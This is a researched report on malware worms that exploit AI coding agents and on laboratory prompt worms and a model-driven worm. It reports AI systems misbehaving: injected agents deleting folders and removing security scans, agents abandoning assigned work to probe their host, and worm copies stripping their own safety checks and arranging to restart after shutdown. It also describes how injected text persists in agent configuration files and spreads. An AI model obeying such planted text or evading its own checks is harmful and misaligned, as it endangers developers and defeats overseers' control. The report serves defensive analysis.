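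Cleaning up took much longer elsewhere. On 11 June, eight days after the first infections, SafeDep found live malware on 665 branches in 123 repositories belonging to 56 accounts. According to SafeDep's *Miasma Worm*, almost all the cleaned repositories, including Microsoft's, had the support of a security team. While a registry can withdraw a bad package for everyone at once, an infected branch remains until its owner deletes it or the code host steps in, and the owners of small projects may not have known that their projects were infected.

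SafeDep says that opening one of these clones in VS Code, Cursor, Claude Code or Gemini would run the program with no further interaction. That slightly overstates the case for any tool that first asks whether the developer trusts the folder.

New variants kept appearing through the summer. OX Security's *New Shai-Hulud npm Malware Variant Steals Credentials from 52640 Monthly Downloads* links one to 173 infected repositories. In July an attacker used Miasma's underlying program in packages from AsyncAPI, a project for describing how services exchange messages. Microsoft (2026) found that blocking setup programs during installation did not stop this attack, because the malicious code ran when a developer's own software loaded the package. Its analysis does not describe a coding agent playing any part.

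IronWorm overlapped in time with Miasma. It reached 57 projects in nine organisations, according to SC Media's report on JFrog's analysis. It made some of its changes to repositories under Claude's name and others under the names of automated services that developers are used to seeing, such as Dependabot. Claude's name was only a disguise and doesn't show that Claude made the changes.

A public malware record dated 26 May, OSV's *MAL 2026 4691* (2026), appears to describe IronWorm. According to the record, the malware stole credentials for AI developer tools, among other things, and used GitHub and npm credentials to alter repositories and publish infected packages. If it does describe IronWorm, that worm also targeted agents' credentials.

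### ChainDrop, August 2026

ChainDrop is the clearest case of an agent worm so far, because three of the four roles are documented for it. It began on 4 August, when an attacker hijacked a developer's GitHub account, according to The Next Web's *A worm tore through npm by making the malware look perfectly legitimate*. The affected projects included Keyv and flat-cache, small data-storage libraries that many other packages depend on. The infected versions carried valid signatures because the projects' own release systems published them.

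The worm left hooks for Claude Code in the repositories it reached, so a coding agent could start it. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the worm also used AI coding tools to remain on infected machines. It stole credentials from these tools too. GitGuardian's researchers counted 469 places where this version looked for credentials, including the settings of AI tools, compared with 189 for earlier versions, according to The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (2026). The article promotes GitGuardian's work, and a longer list of places to search doesn't mean that the worm found more than twice as many secrets.

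ChainDrop had no pause between finding a credential and using it. GitGuardian attributes this to AI agents, but a fixed program republished the packages, as worms had done in 2025 without any agents. The agent only gave the program another occasion to start.

Unit 42 saw ChainDrop run in ten separate environments and found 453 public repositories, across five accounts, that matched the way ChainDrop stored stolen data. All of those repositories were gone by the time Unit 42 published its findings. The control system was harder to remove. Late on the first day, the attacker moved all of it to new servers without having to update the copies of ChainDrop already on victims' machines.

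Another worm release that August infected a code-generation package on npm. Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* describes how the worm could republish itself on PyPI and RubyGems, Ruby's package registry, as well as npm. A developer who publishes in several languages could therefore spread it from one language's community to another.

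### October and November 2026

Tensorlake sells isolated environments for running AI agents safely. On 8 October somebody published a malicious version of Tensorlake's npm package, which developers install on their own machines, outside those environments. The worm stole npm and GitHub tokens and the configuration files of several AI tools, then tried to republish itself through the victim's packages. It could also wipe the victim's files if somebody revoked a stolen token. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) notes that Socket saw similarities to ChainDrop.

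This outbreak stopped early. Researchers spotted the release about 11 minutes after publication, npm removed it, and a clean version followed. The package averages about 12,000 downloads a week, or roughly 13 every 11 minutes. The number of infections could be higher, because npm removed the release some time after researchers spotted it, or lower, because automated scanners and repeated builds account for many downloads.

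On the same day, two GitHub accounts began pushing a credential-stealing workflow into every repository they could write to, including some that had been inactive for ten years. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* describes the attack as a new version of GhostAction, a September 2025 campaign. The workflow searched for keys to AI services among other secrets, but no coding agent helped it run, and Socket had seen no infected packages on PyPI or crates.io resulting from the attack. The article doesn't describe a program that copies itself, so GhostAction was probably mass theft rather than a worm.

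It is less clear whether the testmetest campaign was a worm. SafeDep found 18 npm packages connected with it between 19 and 25 October and at first thought only the attackers' own accounts were involved. IlSoftware.it's *GitHub, il malware si nasconde dove la ricerca non guarda* reports that JFrog then found 42 infected repositories belonging to 11 legitimate owners, with activity going back to July. The repositories contained settings that would start the malware from Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor or VS Code, if the tool allowed it. IlSoftware.it calls testmetest a worm. In its own short summary, JFrog calls the repositories "armed" and links them to a hidden publisher, which leaves open whether the malware copied itself into them or a person with stolen credentials put it there.

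The tampered Claude Code extension of 29 October 2026 was not a worm, because it had no means of spreading to another machine. It was a copy of Anthropic's add-on for code editors with malicious code inserted at the start. The code tried to give the attacker a permanent way to log in to the developer's machine, and it reported which machines appeared to hold cloud credentials. The remote login usually failed because of a mistake in the code and the lack of administrator rights on most machines. Cursor's *Security notice* says that the extension was available in the company's marketplace for about 11 hours and affected at most 5,000 users. Cursor withdrew it, shut down and rebuilt the marketplace, and had the attacker's server taken offline.

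Investigators disagreed about where the malicious version came from. OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) reported that attackers had compromised the official extension, but said that its own copy came from Open VSX, an independent extension store. The security firm Phorion also named Open VSX, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026). Cursor places the malicious version in its own marketplace and has no evidence that it affected the official distribution. Cursor's account of its marketplace's involvement is more convincing, because it would hardly have rebuilt the marketplace and replaced its keys if the fault had lain only with another store. A year earlier, Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) had confirmed that developers leaked a small number of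 Open VSX publishing tokens.

The newest large campaign is wfx-loot, which began on 10 November. An attacker with stolen GitHub credentials pushed a program into thousands of repositories to collect secrets from their build servers, along with tokens for OpenAI, Anthropic, Cursor and Copilot. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) reports that 10,431 of the attacker's preliminary tests reached repositories that the compromised account didn't own but could write to as a collaborator. The attack spread a little through packages, because some projects automatically published whatever was added to their source code. But the attacker appears to have run it from outside with a stock of stolen tokens, and neither Help Net Security nor Aikido, the security company that discovered it, describes it as self-copying.

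JFrog's list of incidents, last updated on 18 November, also includes two hijacked packages that developers use to build AI applications: Microsoft's agent-framework and LiteLLM, which connects programs to different model providers. Both stole credentials. JFrog's summaries don't mention a worm in either.

### What the agents did in each case

In the table, "yes" means that an investigator has documented the role, and a dash means that nobody has.

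| Case | Worm? | Target of theft | Automatic trigger | Means of staying | Decision-maker in the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nx, August 2025 | No | – (agents searched for secrets) | – | – | – |
| Shai-Hulud, September and November 2025 | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| SANDWORM_MODE, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | – | Partly: a malicious tool server in the assistant's settings | – |
| Cline, February 2026 | No | – (a review agent let the attacker in) | – | – | – |
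| CanisterWorm, March 2026 | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Mini Shai-Hulud, April and May 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Miasma, June 2026 | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| IronWorm, May and June 2026 | Yes | Probably | – (false use of Claude's name) | – | – |
| ChainDrop, August 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Tensorlake, October 2026 | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| GhostAction, October 2026 | Probably not | Keys to AI services | – | – | – |
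| testmetest, October 2026 | Unclear | – | Yes | – | – |
| Tampered Claude Code extension, October 2026 | No | – | Yes: loading the extension ran the code | – (it used the operating system's own start-up functions) | – |
| wfx-loot, November 2026 | No | Yes | – | – | – |

The last column is empty, but two cases come closest. In the Nx case, agents decided which files looked valuable, and in the Cline case, an agent acted on a stranger's text, which led to a poisoned release. The agents didn't choose the next victim in either case. Attackers have had little reason to delegate that choice, because a program that publishes to every package it can reach will spread without selecting its targets carefully.

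A dash is weaker evidence than a "yes", because investigators usually publish within hours or days, concentrate on what victims must do immediately, and may never return to a minor function. But a model directing the spread would have been the most newsworthy feature of any of these worms, so the companies that analyzed them would have had every reason to report it.

### How reliable the counts are

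Most of the figures come from companies that sell protection against such attacks. JFrog's *Shai-Hulud npm supply chain attack* ends its instructions for victims with an offer to demonstrate the company's product for blocking malicious packages. Socket's *Cursor Removes Malicious Claude Code 2.1.313 Extension From Its Marketplace* invites companies under attack to call the sales team and lists Anthropic as a customer. Endor Labs sells a package firewall, GitGuardian sells tools that find exposed credentials, and Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 mentions that the company's existing products detected ChainDrop. Microsoft also sells security software. It was an investigator, a victim and, because it owns GitHub, which runs npm, the operator of the affected services.

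These interests are more likely to lead to dramatic descriptions than to invented numbers, because several rivals usually examine the same malicious packages and could easily expose an exaggerated list. When their totals differ, it is often because they counted at different times or counted different things.

For the wave of 19 May 2026, the published counts are close, with 317 packages in the title of SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again*, 314 in IlSoftware.it and 323 in Pico. The totals for ChainDrop differ much more. Microsoft counted 444 packages, while Aikido counted more than 1,300, according to TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*. Aikido's figure was published by 5 August, a day after the outbreak began, so a later count doesn't easily explain the gap. One company may have included packages that the other classed as a separate attack, or counted versions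 instead of packages. Until somebody reconciles the lists, the safe description is "at least several hundred". The difference for testmetest is easier to explain. JFrog lists 25 package names and SafeDep lists 18, but JFrog's list includes harmless releases that the attackers used as cover.

What each source counts matters more than any of these discrepancies. Headlines said that wfx-loot had hit tens of thousands of repositories. Aikido counted 61,764 in which the attacker had opened a harmless test change to see whether a stolen token worked. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Атака вышла за пределы GitHub* (2026) that 8,093 received malicious code. Help Net Security says that the code ran and sent out secrets in more than 1,800. So about 3% of the repositories in the largest figure are known to have leaked secrets.

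There is seldom an equivalent of that last number for the worms. Investigators can count infected packages and look up their downloads because registries are public, but they can't see most of the machines on which the code ran. Microsoft associates roughly two billion monthly downloads with the packages in ChainDrop, but that figure is for a normal month, when the packages are clean. Unit 42's ten environments are observed infections, but only among systems it could see. The real total for ChainDrop is somewhere between those two numbers, and nobody has published a good estimate.

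### Lemmer-Webber's four predictions

On 5 March 2026 Lemmer-Webber wrote that the first AI agent worm was "months away, if that". Whether she was right about the date depends on what counts as an agent worm. If a worm only has to use an agent's access, SANDWORM_MODE already qualified, and Socket had disclosed it 13 days before her post. But she evidently meant a more autonomous worm, directed by a language model, and no such worm had appeared in the wild by mid-November.

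Her first prediction was that the outbreak would begin in an open-source project that used automated review or code generation. The Cline incident fits that description, but it happened before she wrote and wasn't a worm. The worms that followed got in through a tampered release process at TanStack and a hijacked developer account in ChainDrop. Some of the affected projects probably used AI tools, as many projects now do, but that would confirm the prediction only if the tool let the worm in, and nobody has documented that for any of the worms.

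She also expected it to happen in free and open-source software, and to use local credentials to spread to other projects. Both predictions came true repeatedly, in Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma and ChainDrop. They were the safest of her four predictions, because Shai-Hulud had already met both conditions in September 2025. They show that she understood how these worms spread, but not that agents changed how they do it.

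Her fourth and boldest prediction was that the worm would be nondeterministic, meaning that it wouldn't behave the same way each time and would probably switch techniques between attacks. The evidence so far is against this. When Datadog Security Labs examined the published Shai-Hulud code, it found ready-made modules for each job, including one set that infected repositories and packages. Mini Shai-Hulud had four ways of spreading, but its author had written them all in advance. JFrog found ten different-looking versions of the main file in testmetest, but all ten unpacked to the same program. Researchers have built worms that let a model choose the attack, but only in the laboratory.

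Lemmer-Webber advised open-source developers to avoid agent-based coding and review tools. Doing so would have removed one trigger and one hiding place for the worms of 2026, but it wouldn't have protected a developer who installed an infected package. In several of these outbreaks, VS Code could also start the malware from an infected repository with no agent present. Lemmer-Webber had warned that a worm that began among users of agents would end up on the machines of people who had never chosen to use one.

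## Can text alone spread from agent to agent?

In laboratory tests, text has spread through as many as five agents in a row on unmodified agent software, and between agents from different developers. Nobody has documented a prompt worm spreading in the wild. Laboratory success rates range from 0% to 100%, depending mostly on which model the victim's agent uses and whether the worm travels as a fixed file or a model has to restate it in its own words.

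### What the text has to do

A prompt worm spreads only if an agent reads its text, obeys it, keeps it after the session ends, and passes it on in a form that still works on the next agent.

Getting an agent to read a worm's instructions is easier than getting it to follow them. Compliance is also harder to get than with an ordinary prompt injection, which usually calls for a single action. For a worm to spread, the agent has to save something, act on it later and send it to others, and the attacker isn't there to try different wording if the agent doesn't comply.

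To outlast the session, the text has to be saved somewhere the agent will read again. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) describe three steps: the attacker's text enters a lasting file, the agent later reads that file back into the model's context, and the model then takes a risky action. They argue that the second step is the dangerous one. An ordinary program can usually read a malicious text file safely as long as it doesn't run it, but reading one may change what a language model does next.

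They also showed that persisting in an agent and spreading to others are separate abilities. When they turned off messaging in one agent framework, the text stayed in the agent's files but reached no other agents. When they turned off file writing instead, the agent passed the text on but did not keep it. A worm that isn't saved to files could still spread among running agents, but restarting an agent would remove it.

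### Morris II, AgentHopper and Word

The first well-known prompt worm was Morris II, which Cohen, Bitton and Nassi described in 2024 and named after the Morris worm of 1988. It attacked email assistants that look up old messages to help write new ones. The assistant stores an infected email with its past messages. When it later retrieves that email to draft a reply, the email's text causes the model to copy that text into the reply. The recipient's assistant then stores the reply, and the cycle repeats without anyone clicking on anything.

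The researchers tested Morris II on ChatGPT, Gemini and the open-source model LLaVA, according to Elgan, in *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems*. The email assistants were simplified ones in a test environment. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ClawWorm*, dismiss such set-ups as "toy sandboxes", though they were promoting a rival demonstration. Unlike later worms, Morris II also relied on chance, because the infected email did nothing until the assistant happened to retrieve it.

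The security researcher Johann Rehberger brought the idea to coding agents in 2025 with a proof of concept called AgentHopper. When a coding agent read an instruction hidden in a repository, flaws in several real products allowed the instruction to start a program. The program wrote the same instruction into the developer's other repositories and uploaded them, so that other developers' agents could read it. AgentHopper was a hybrid of a prompt worm and a package worm, because text got it onto each machine but ordinary code made the copies. A model's refusal or copying error therefore could not interrupt that step.

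*AI Worming through Word* (Willison, 2026) reports a more recent case, which Håkon Måløy found in Copilot for Word, Microsoft's writing assistant. If someone uses a document with hidden instructions as source material, Copilot may copy the instructions into the new document. The new document can then pass them on in the same way, without the attacker's original. Each further copy still depends on a person choosing an infected document as a source, so this worm would spread only as fast as people reuse infected documents.

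### AgentWorm

The largest published test of a prompt worm is AgentWorm, the attack in which an agent writes malicious text into its own configuration file. It targets OpenClaw, the personal agent that the Cline attacker installed on users' machines. OpenClaw can run commands and edit files like a coding agent, though coding isn't its main purpose. It also runs continuously and joins group chats on services such as Telegram and Discord, often alongside other people's agents.

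The test begins with one infected agent. When a clean agent joins its chat, the infected one tries to pass on the worm by sending a link to a web page that contains the worm's instructions, recommending a skill whose setup steps contain them, or pasting them into the chat. If the clean agent follows them, it adds the worm to its own configuration file in two places, so that one part takes effect at the start of every session and the other whenever a new agent appears.

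Zhang and colleagues tested each route with three payloads, which collected details identifying the computer, wasted its processing power, or fetched further instructions from a server. They ran 2,250 trials on five models, an average of 50 for each combination of model, route and payload. A trial counted as a success only if the agent saved the worm, ran the payload after a restart and passed the worm on. This happened in 63% of trials overall and in 82% of those that used a shared skill.

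The agents that refused the worm generally did so when asked to change their configuration, and said they were being cautious. Once the text was in the configuration file, agents treated it as their owner's instructions and nearly always spread it. For four of the models, agents saved the worm in 79% of trials and passed it on in 76%. In an earlier set of trials, all 166 agents that saved the worm went on to spread it. Three infected agents went through five restarts each, and none removed it.

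The earlier trials come from the paper's first version, which called the attack ClawWorm and reported a success rate of 85%. All 180 trials ran OpenClaw on MiniMax M2.5, an unusually compliant model, so the figure doesn't show how often the attack succeeds when OpenClaw runs on other models. In the current version, the rate on MiniMax M2.5 is 84%, so the attack had not become weaker. The average fell because the researchers added models that resist better, including Kimi K2.5, which has a rate of 40%.

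As an estimate of the probability that a worm spreads from one agent to the next, the 63% is too low in one respect. It excludes trials in which the worm spread but its payload failed, and a worm doesn't need a payload. The figure may be too high in other respects. In the first version, the infected agent could make up to three attempts per trial, with up to four turns of conversation in each. The researchers counted the worm as passed on when the agent sent a suitable message, whether or not anyone obeyed it. They had also installed the malicious skills in advance, so the trials didn't test whether a real agent, or its owner, would fetch one from a public marketplace.

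OpenClaw was unmodified and ran with its default settings, but the network around it was artificial. In the first version, all the agents ran on one computer, and a relay program stood in for the chat services. The chats contained no people and no other conversation.

The researchers then repeated the attack on Hermes Agent, an independently developed framework from Nous Research. With MiniMax M2.5 and a malicious skill, the attack succeeded 57% of the time on Hermes and 91% on OpenClaw, which shows that a framework's design matters even when the model is the same. Hermes scans skills at installation, and its scanner blocked the original payloads every time, so the researchers had to rework them. Hermes also loads only a short description of each skill at the start and reads the rest when a task needs it, so the worm had fewer chances to run.

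In the closed testbed, the web route never worked on Hermes because Hermes refuses to open addresses on the local machine or a private network. That rule would not block a page on the public internet, so the failure is weak evidence about real attacks.

### Why the text wears out

A model that passes on a message may shorten, tidy or reword it, and each new version becomes the source for the next. The worm then loses meaning as it spreads from agent to agent.

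The first version of the AgentWorm paper reports that pasted instructions can become weaker and less specific as they spread from agent to agent. It describes five chains of up to five hops, where each hop is one agent's attempt to infect another. All ten of the first and second hops succeeded, but only ten of the twelve later ones did. Along the way, an order from a coordinator turned into a suggestion from a fellow agent, and the exact steps for changing the configuration file became vague or disappeared.

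Two failures could easily be chance. The current version tested 30 chains for each route, and the difference is clearer there.

| Route | What the infected agent has to reproduce | Full success in single trials (four models) | Success per hop in chains | Average chain length, out of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | A link | 54% | 86% | 4.1 hops |
| Shared skill | The name of a package | 81% | 96% | 4.8 hops |
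| Pasted text | The whole set of instructions | 59% | 74% | 3.0 hops |

The two percentages in each row measure different things, so they can't be compared directly, but the ranking of the routes can. Pasted text did slightly better than the web page in single trials but clearly worse in chains, as one would expect if the text loses meaning as it passes from agent to agent. That loss doesn't explain every failure, because the web route also failed on 14% of hops even though the page was the same every time.

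Differences in the success rate per hop compound as the chain gets longer. If the rate stayed constant, about 82% of chains would make it through five hops at 96% per hop, compared with about 22% at 74%.

The web page and the skill survive repeated copying better than pasted text because the model only has to reproduce a short reference to them. The full instructions stay on a server or in a marketplace, so every new victim gets the original. However, removing that one page or package disarms all the copies that point to it. Pasted text has no central source to remove, but it degrades as agents copy it.

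Coding agents mostly share work through repositories, which are closer to the fixed routes. When Karim clones Ines's project, he gets her configuration files exactly as they were, however many people have cloned it before him. The instructions could deteriorate only when an agent rewrites them in another project, and an agent that can run commands can copy the file instead. So loss of meaning is probably a weak obstacle on the route that matters most to software developers.

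Attackers may also be able to choose text that keeps its effect after a model summarises or paraphrases it. Zha and Wang built an automated search for such text. They report that the resulting text preserved more of the attacker's intent to persist and spread than ordinary text did, but give no figures. Heavy compression still damaged the exact wording.

### Crossing from one framework to another

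In a study published in May 2026, Zha and Wang examined whether one text could infect agents built on different software. They tested three open-source frameworks, which they don't name because the developers were still working on fixes. Each was real software connected to a messaging service such as Slack or Telegram, but the researchers controlled every account and agent.

In each framework, a single message from an unprivileged account led to a chain of three infections. A chain that crossed between frameworks also reached three hops, without any changes to suit the new framework. No person had to do anything after the first message, because these agents wake on a schedule, read a file of pending tasks and carry them out. Text in that file goes back into the model's input at the next scheduled turn.

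The researchers first analysed the frameworks' source code for files of this kind, and found 31 that an agent could write to and would later read back. The frameworks present the contents of 26 of them to the model as part of a user's request, and the other five as part of the background instructions. Models were more likely to obey text in the first group. A task list may therefore be a better place for a worm than a file of policies, even though the policy file looks more authoritative to a person.

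In another test, an infected agent that could only handle files and send messages passed the text to an agent that could run commands, which carried out the attacker's instructions. This resembles the relay Matsuoka imagined, in which weak agents pass an instruction along until it reaches a powerful one.

These results are harder to assess than AgentWorm's because most are ticks in a table, with no indication of how many attempts failed. Zha and Wang tested two small models, GPT-4o-mini from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025. They report that both complied 100% of the time, but they don't give the number of trials. The study is good evidence that a single text can cross between frameworks, but it doesn't reliably show how often that would happen.

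They conclude that the weakness lies in the design of agents and not in any particular model. Two compliant models aren't enough to establish that, and the AgentWorm results suggest that the model matters, since attacks succeeded less than half as often against Kimi K2.5 as against MiniMax M2.5 on identical software.

### Ideas that spread through a team of coding agents

The worms described so far carry instructions for an agent to follow. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues) tested whether a belief could spread because the agents that adopted it chose to promote it. The preprint came from the Anthropic Fellows Program and the Swiss university EPFL in August 2026.

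In one experiment, six agents shared a software project. They took tasks from a common list, edited files, ran commands, messaged each other and kept notes in memory files. The researchers infected one agent by writing a belief, and a desire to spread it, into its basic instructions. The beliefs concerned the welfare of AI systems, the welfare of whales, the supremacy of one country, and the supremacy of AI over humans. The infected agent could only send messages, so it had to persuade the others.

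The researchers got the most contagious versions by having a model, Kimi K2.5, write variations over many rounds and keeping those that spread best. At the end, each agent learned that it was about to lose its context and had one last chance to write notes. A second model then graded the notes, and an agent counted as infected only if its notes plainly advocated the belief.

Belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. The harmless beliefs spread much more widely, including in the models where AI supremacy did not. DeepSeek was an exception with AI welfare, apparently because it failed to write to its memory file, so the test could not register an infection. The researchers suggest that more capable models may resist harmful ideas better. But Haiku is a small,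 inexpensive model, so its training may matter more than its general ability.

Infected agents changed their behaviour. In one run with the whale belief, agents set up a project to record and protect whale sounds. In another, with the AI supremacy belief, they abandoned their assigned work and began probing the cloud environment that hosted them. Even the whale belief might be enough for an attacker who wanted to disrupt a company's software project, since a harmless cause can still lead agents to neglect their work.

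In a second arrangement, the infected agent could reach only one other agent, which had to pass the belief on to the rest. Adoption was low because that agent usually failed to do so, although the belief did spread in some trials. The researchers had selected the wording for its success in a team where every agent received the first agent's messages directly, and text that convinces an agent doesn't necessarily make it try to convince others. AgentWorm avoids this problem by writing a persistent instruction into the configuration file.

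The study used real models, but the team and its project were artificial. It also assumed the first infection, so the preprint doesn't show that an outsider could have got the belief into the team. The preprint describes the threat as real but limited. It finds that agents without a task or identity of their own are easier to infect, and most coding agents have a task. A short warning in the agents' instructions made them nearly immune in these tests.

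### OpenAI's self-copying injections

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had followed prompt injections that copy themselves. It had found the first such injection in June, while using automated attackers to train GPT-5.6. The main attacker, described in OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), is a model that learns by repeatedly attacking other models in simulated situations. In each situation, it controls something an outsider might control, such as the body of an email or part of a file.

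According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), OpenAI gave the attacker an extra goal in these experiments, which was to make the victim repeat the injection somewhere others could see it. In the simplest example, a user asks an assistant to answer an email and book a training session. A note hidden in the email asks for a reply in Spanish that quotes the entire message. The assistant complies, so its reply also contains the note. Quoting the original message is so common in email that a person might not find it suspicious.

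Other examples did more damage. A false system warning in a dataset led an agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes another example, in which a false note led an agent to remove a security scan from a build script. This example is the most worrying for software teams because the scan might have caught the next infection.

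The attacks in the email and file examples worked on experimental versions of a small model, GPT-5.4-mini. A more elaborate attack, through a series of Slack messages, also worked on the larger GPT-5.5. Neither CBINEWS nor Cross reports how often any of the attacks succeeded.

Everything happened in simulation, with no real emails sent or files deleted. Cross also points out that OpenAI's examples show one agent reproducing the text, but no second agent reading the copy and repeating it. The examples demonstrate the step that makes a worm possible, but they don't measure spread along a chain of agents, as AgentWorm does. OpenAI has seen no sign of such injections in real incidents and now trains its models against them.

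### From the laboratory to real networks

An attacker outside the laboratory would face obstacles that most of these tests left out, several of which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Real chats are full of other messages that compete for the agent's attention, and a person may notice when one agent asks another to change its settings. Some owners have tightened their agents' permissions. Chat services limit the length and format of messages and filter some of them. Zhang and colleagues expect a real worm to spread more slowly than theirs and succeed less often at each hop.

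The mixture of models could matter even more. As a rough estimate, if each hop succeeded as often as a full AgentWorm trial, a worm would get through a chain of five agents about 42% of the time if they all ran MiniMax M2.5, and about 1% of the time if they all ran Kimi K2.5. A real network contains many models, including some that entirely rejected the harmful texts in the mind-virus tests. But a worm doesn't need to get through any particular chain, because one infected agent can try many others. It can also spread well in a company that runs the same model everywhere.

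Whether agents meet often enough for a worm to spread is less certain. OpenClaw agents share group chats, so a single message can reach a new victim. Developers' coding agents more often encounter each other's work in repositories, bug reports and code reviews. None of these studies measured how often one developer's agent reads text written by another developer's agent, so a success rate per contact can't be used to forecast spread.

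An injection developed in simulation can also work on a live agent. OpenAI let GPT-Red practise against a simulated copy of an AI-run vending machine in its office, then used the resulting attack on the real one. The attack changed prices and cancelled another customer's order, as planned, but it did not copy itself. Måløy's finding in Copilot for Word, a real product, suggests that self-copying text can work outside purpose-built test agents.

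An attacker who already has stolen credentials gains little by asking a model to copy the worm, which may partly explain why no prompt worms are known in the wild. Text is more useful to an attacker who has no credentials and can only post a comment or send an email, but then the text alone has to get past the victim's model. A worm can combine both methods, as AgentHopper did, and package worms such as Mini Shai-Hulud already write to the configuration files that a prompt worm would use. A prompt worm may therefore first appear in the wild as an additional way for a package worm to spread.

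## Can a worm use a model to choose its own attacks?

A worm can use a model to choose its own attacks in the laboratory. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Toronto worm that used a language model to work out an attack on each machine it reached. It took control of about 70% of a deliberately vulnerable network without human help. Nobody has documented such a worm in the wild. The laboratory worms also brought their own model or used one the researchers supplied, so they are only indirect evidence about a worm that uses the victim's coding agent.

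### Fixed and generated attacks

An ordinary worm, such as Mini Shai-Hulud, carries a list of attacks that its author chose before releasing it. WannaCry and NotPetya carried ready-made attacks on known software flaws. If nothing on the list works on a machine, the worm can't get in, so defenders can stop it by closing the holes those attacks use.

A model-driven worm starts with a goal and some general tools. On each new machine, it checks which programs are running, guesses at a weakness, writes an attack and reads the result. If the attack fails, the model can correct it or try something else. If one flaw is patched, the worm can look for another. This flexibility is most useful against weaknesses that differ between machines, such as a badly set permission or a reused password, because no single prewritten attack would fit them all.

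Even the Toronto worm relied partly on prewritten code. Its model made so many mistakes when installing the worm on new machines that the researchers wrote tools to do most of that work. The model chose and wrote the attacks, and took over the installation only when the tools ran into problems.

### The Toronto worm

Guan and colleagues built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines to imitate a company's network. The machines included Linux and Windows servers, workstations, and small devices such as a printer and a camera. Each machine had at least one planted weakness. Some weaknesses were well-known software flaws, and others were mistakes such as a default password or a service that required no login.

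The model dated from 2025 and was open-weight, which means anyone can download it and run it on their own hardware. It fit on one graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory. The researchers gave it no extra training and have not named it.

Models of this size tend to lose track of long tasks, repeat attacks that have already failed and write faulty code. The worm's harness compensated by dividing the work into eight phases, from finding machines to launching a copy, and showing the model only what it needed for the current phase. It also used separate calls to the model to plan an attack, check the plan against earlier failures and carry it out. Copies of the worm shared any passwords they found. A copy on a machine without a suitable GPU could send its prompts to a model on an infected machine that had one.

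In 15 seven-day runs, the worm took administrator control of an average of 23.1 machines and started a copy of itself on 20.4. The copies reached 5.1 generations on average and seven at most. The 23.1 machines are 70% of the 33 on the network. The researchers describe them as 73.8% of the network, but that figure is the share of the 31.3 machines whose weakness the worm had correctly identified.

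Most individual attempts failed. Guan and colleagues report a 44% success rate for breaking in, but their per-machine results add up to 337 successes in 996 attempts, or about 34%. The higher figure probably leaves out attempts in which the worm never found the right weakness. When it found the right weakness but still failed, the attack code was usually faulty. The worm made up for failures by trying again, often from a different copy. Over the 15 runs, 53 of 54 attempts on one machine failed, while attempts on another succeeded every time.

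Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm took control of them in 41 of 67 attempts. The harness gave it public descriptions of the flaws, including instructions for exploiting two of the three machines, so it did not discover the flaws itself. But turning a public description into a working attack normally takes a skilled person some time, which owners rely on to install the patch.

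The worm also did things that nobody had asked for. Copies sometimes removed a safety check from their own code, or deleted a target's address from the list of machines they were forbidden to attack. In two runs, a copy set itself to restart if somebody shut it down. The researchers had put the real barriers outside the virtual machines, where the worm couldn't change them, and those barriers held.

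The network was much easier to attack than a real one. Every machine was vulnerable and could connect to every other, none had software to detect or block an attack, and the worm started from inside. It still needed about five days to reach half the machines. In the main runs, the researchers supplied 30 GPUs to run the model, so those runs did not test whether the worm could set up its own model as it spread. In a separate test of this, the worm started with administrator logins and installed both the model and a working copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts.

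The study did not test spread through software packages because Guan and colleagues deliberately left supply-chain weaknesses out of the network. Other researchers can't yet repeat the experiment because the team has withheld important details to avoid helping attackers. David Lie, a Toronto professor who was not directly involved, called the work a "wake-up call" in Scientific American. He is not wholly independent, as Guan and colleagues thank him in the paper for feedback on the manuscript.

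### An accident with administrator logins

Guan and colleagues excluded one run from their averages because they had accidentally packaged a configuration file with the worm's code. The file contained the settings for building the test network, including the administrator logins for its machines. The worm found the logins and shared them among its active copies. The copies could then log in without having to find a flaw in each machine and write a working attack, so the worm's spread accelerated sharply.

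After 80 hours, the researchers shut down the copies by hand but missed one. That copy still had the logins and passed them to the new copies it made, so the worm spread through the network a second time. The logins worked only on machines inside the test network and gave no access to the systems that contained the experiment.

This is the closest laboratory evidence on how much credentials matter to a worm. It comes from one unplanned run, and the logins gave access to the whole network, which few stolen credentials would do. But the acceleration has a straightforward explanation, since a valid login removed the need to write working attack code, the hardest part of the ordinary runs.

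In the ordinary runs, the way into five of the machines was a password reused from elsewhere on the network, and the worm's success rate on them ranged from 24% to 88%. Guan and colleagues describe these attacks as hit-or-miss because they depend on whether the worm has already collected the password from another machine. In the accident, the worm got every login it needed from a single file.

If Ines's laptop contained a cloud key for managing all her employer's servers, a worm that found it could skip most of the work that took the Toronto worm days. The second wave also shows that if defenders stop the malware without replacing the credentials it has found, one surviving copy can start the spread again.

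The accident is weaker evidence that a model helps. A fixed program could have tried the same logins on the same machines, much as package worms already use every publishing token they find. The model's advantage was probably that it could recognise a useful file without a list of locations to check.

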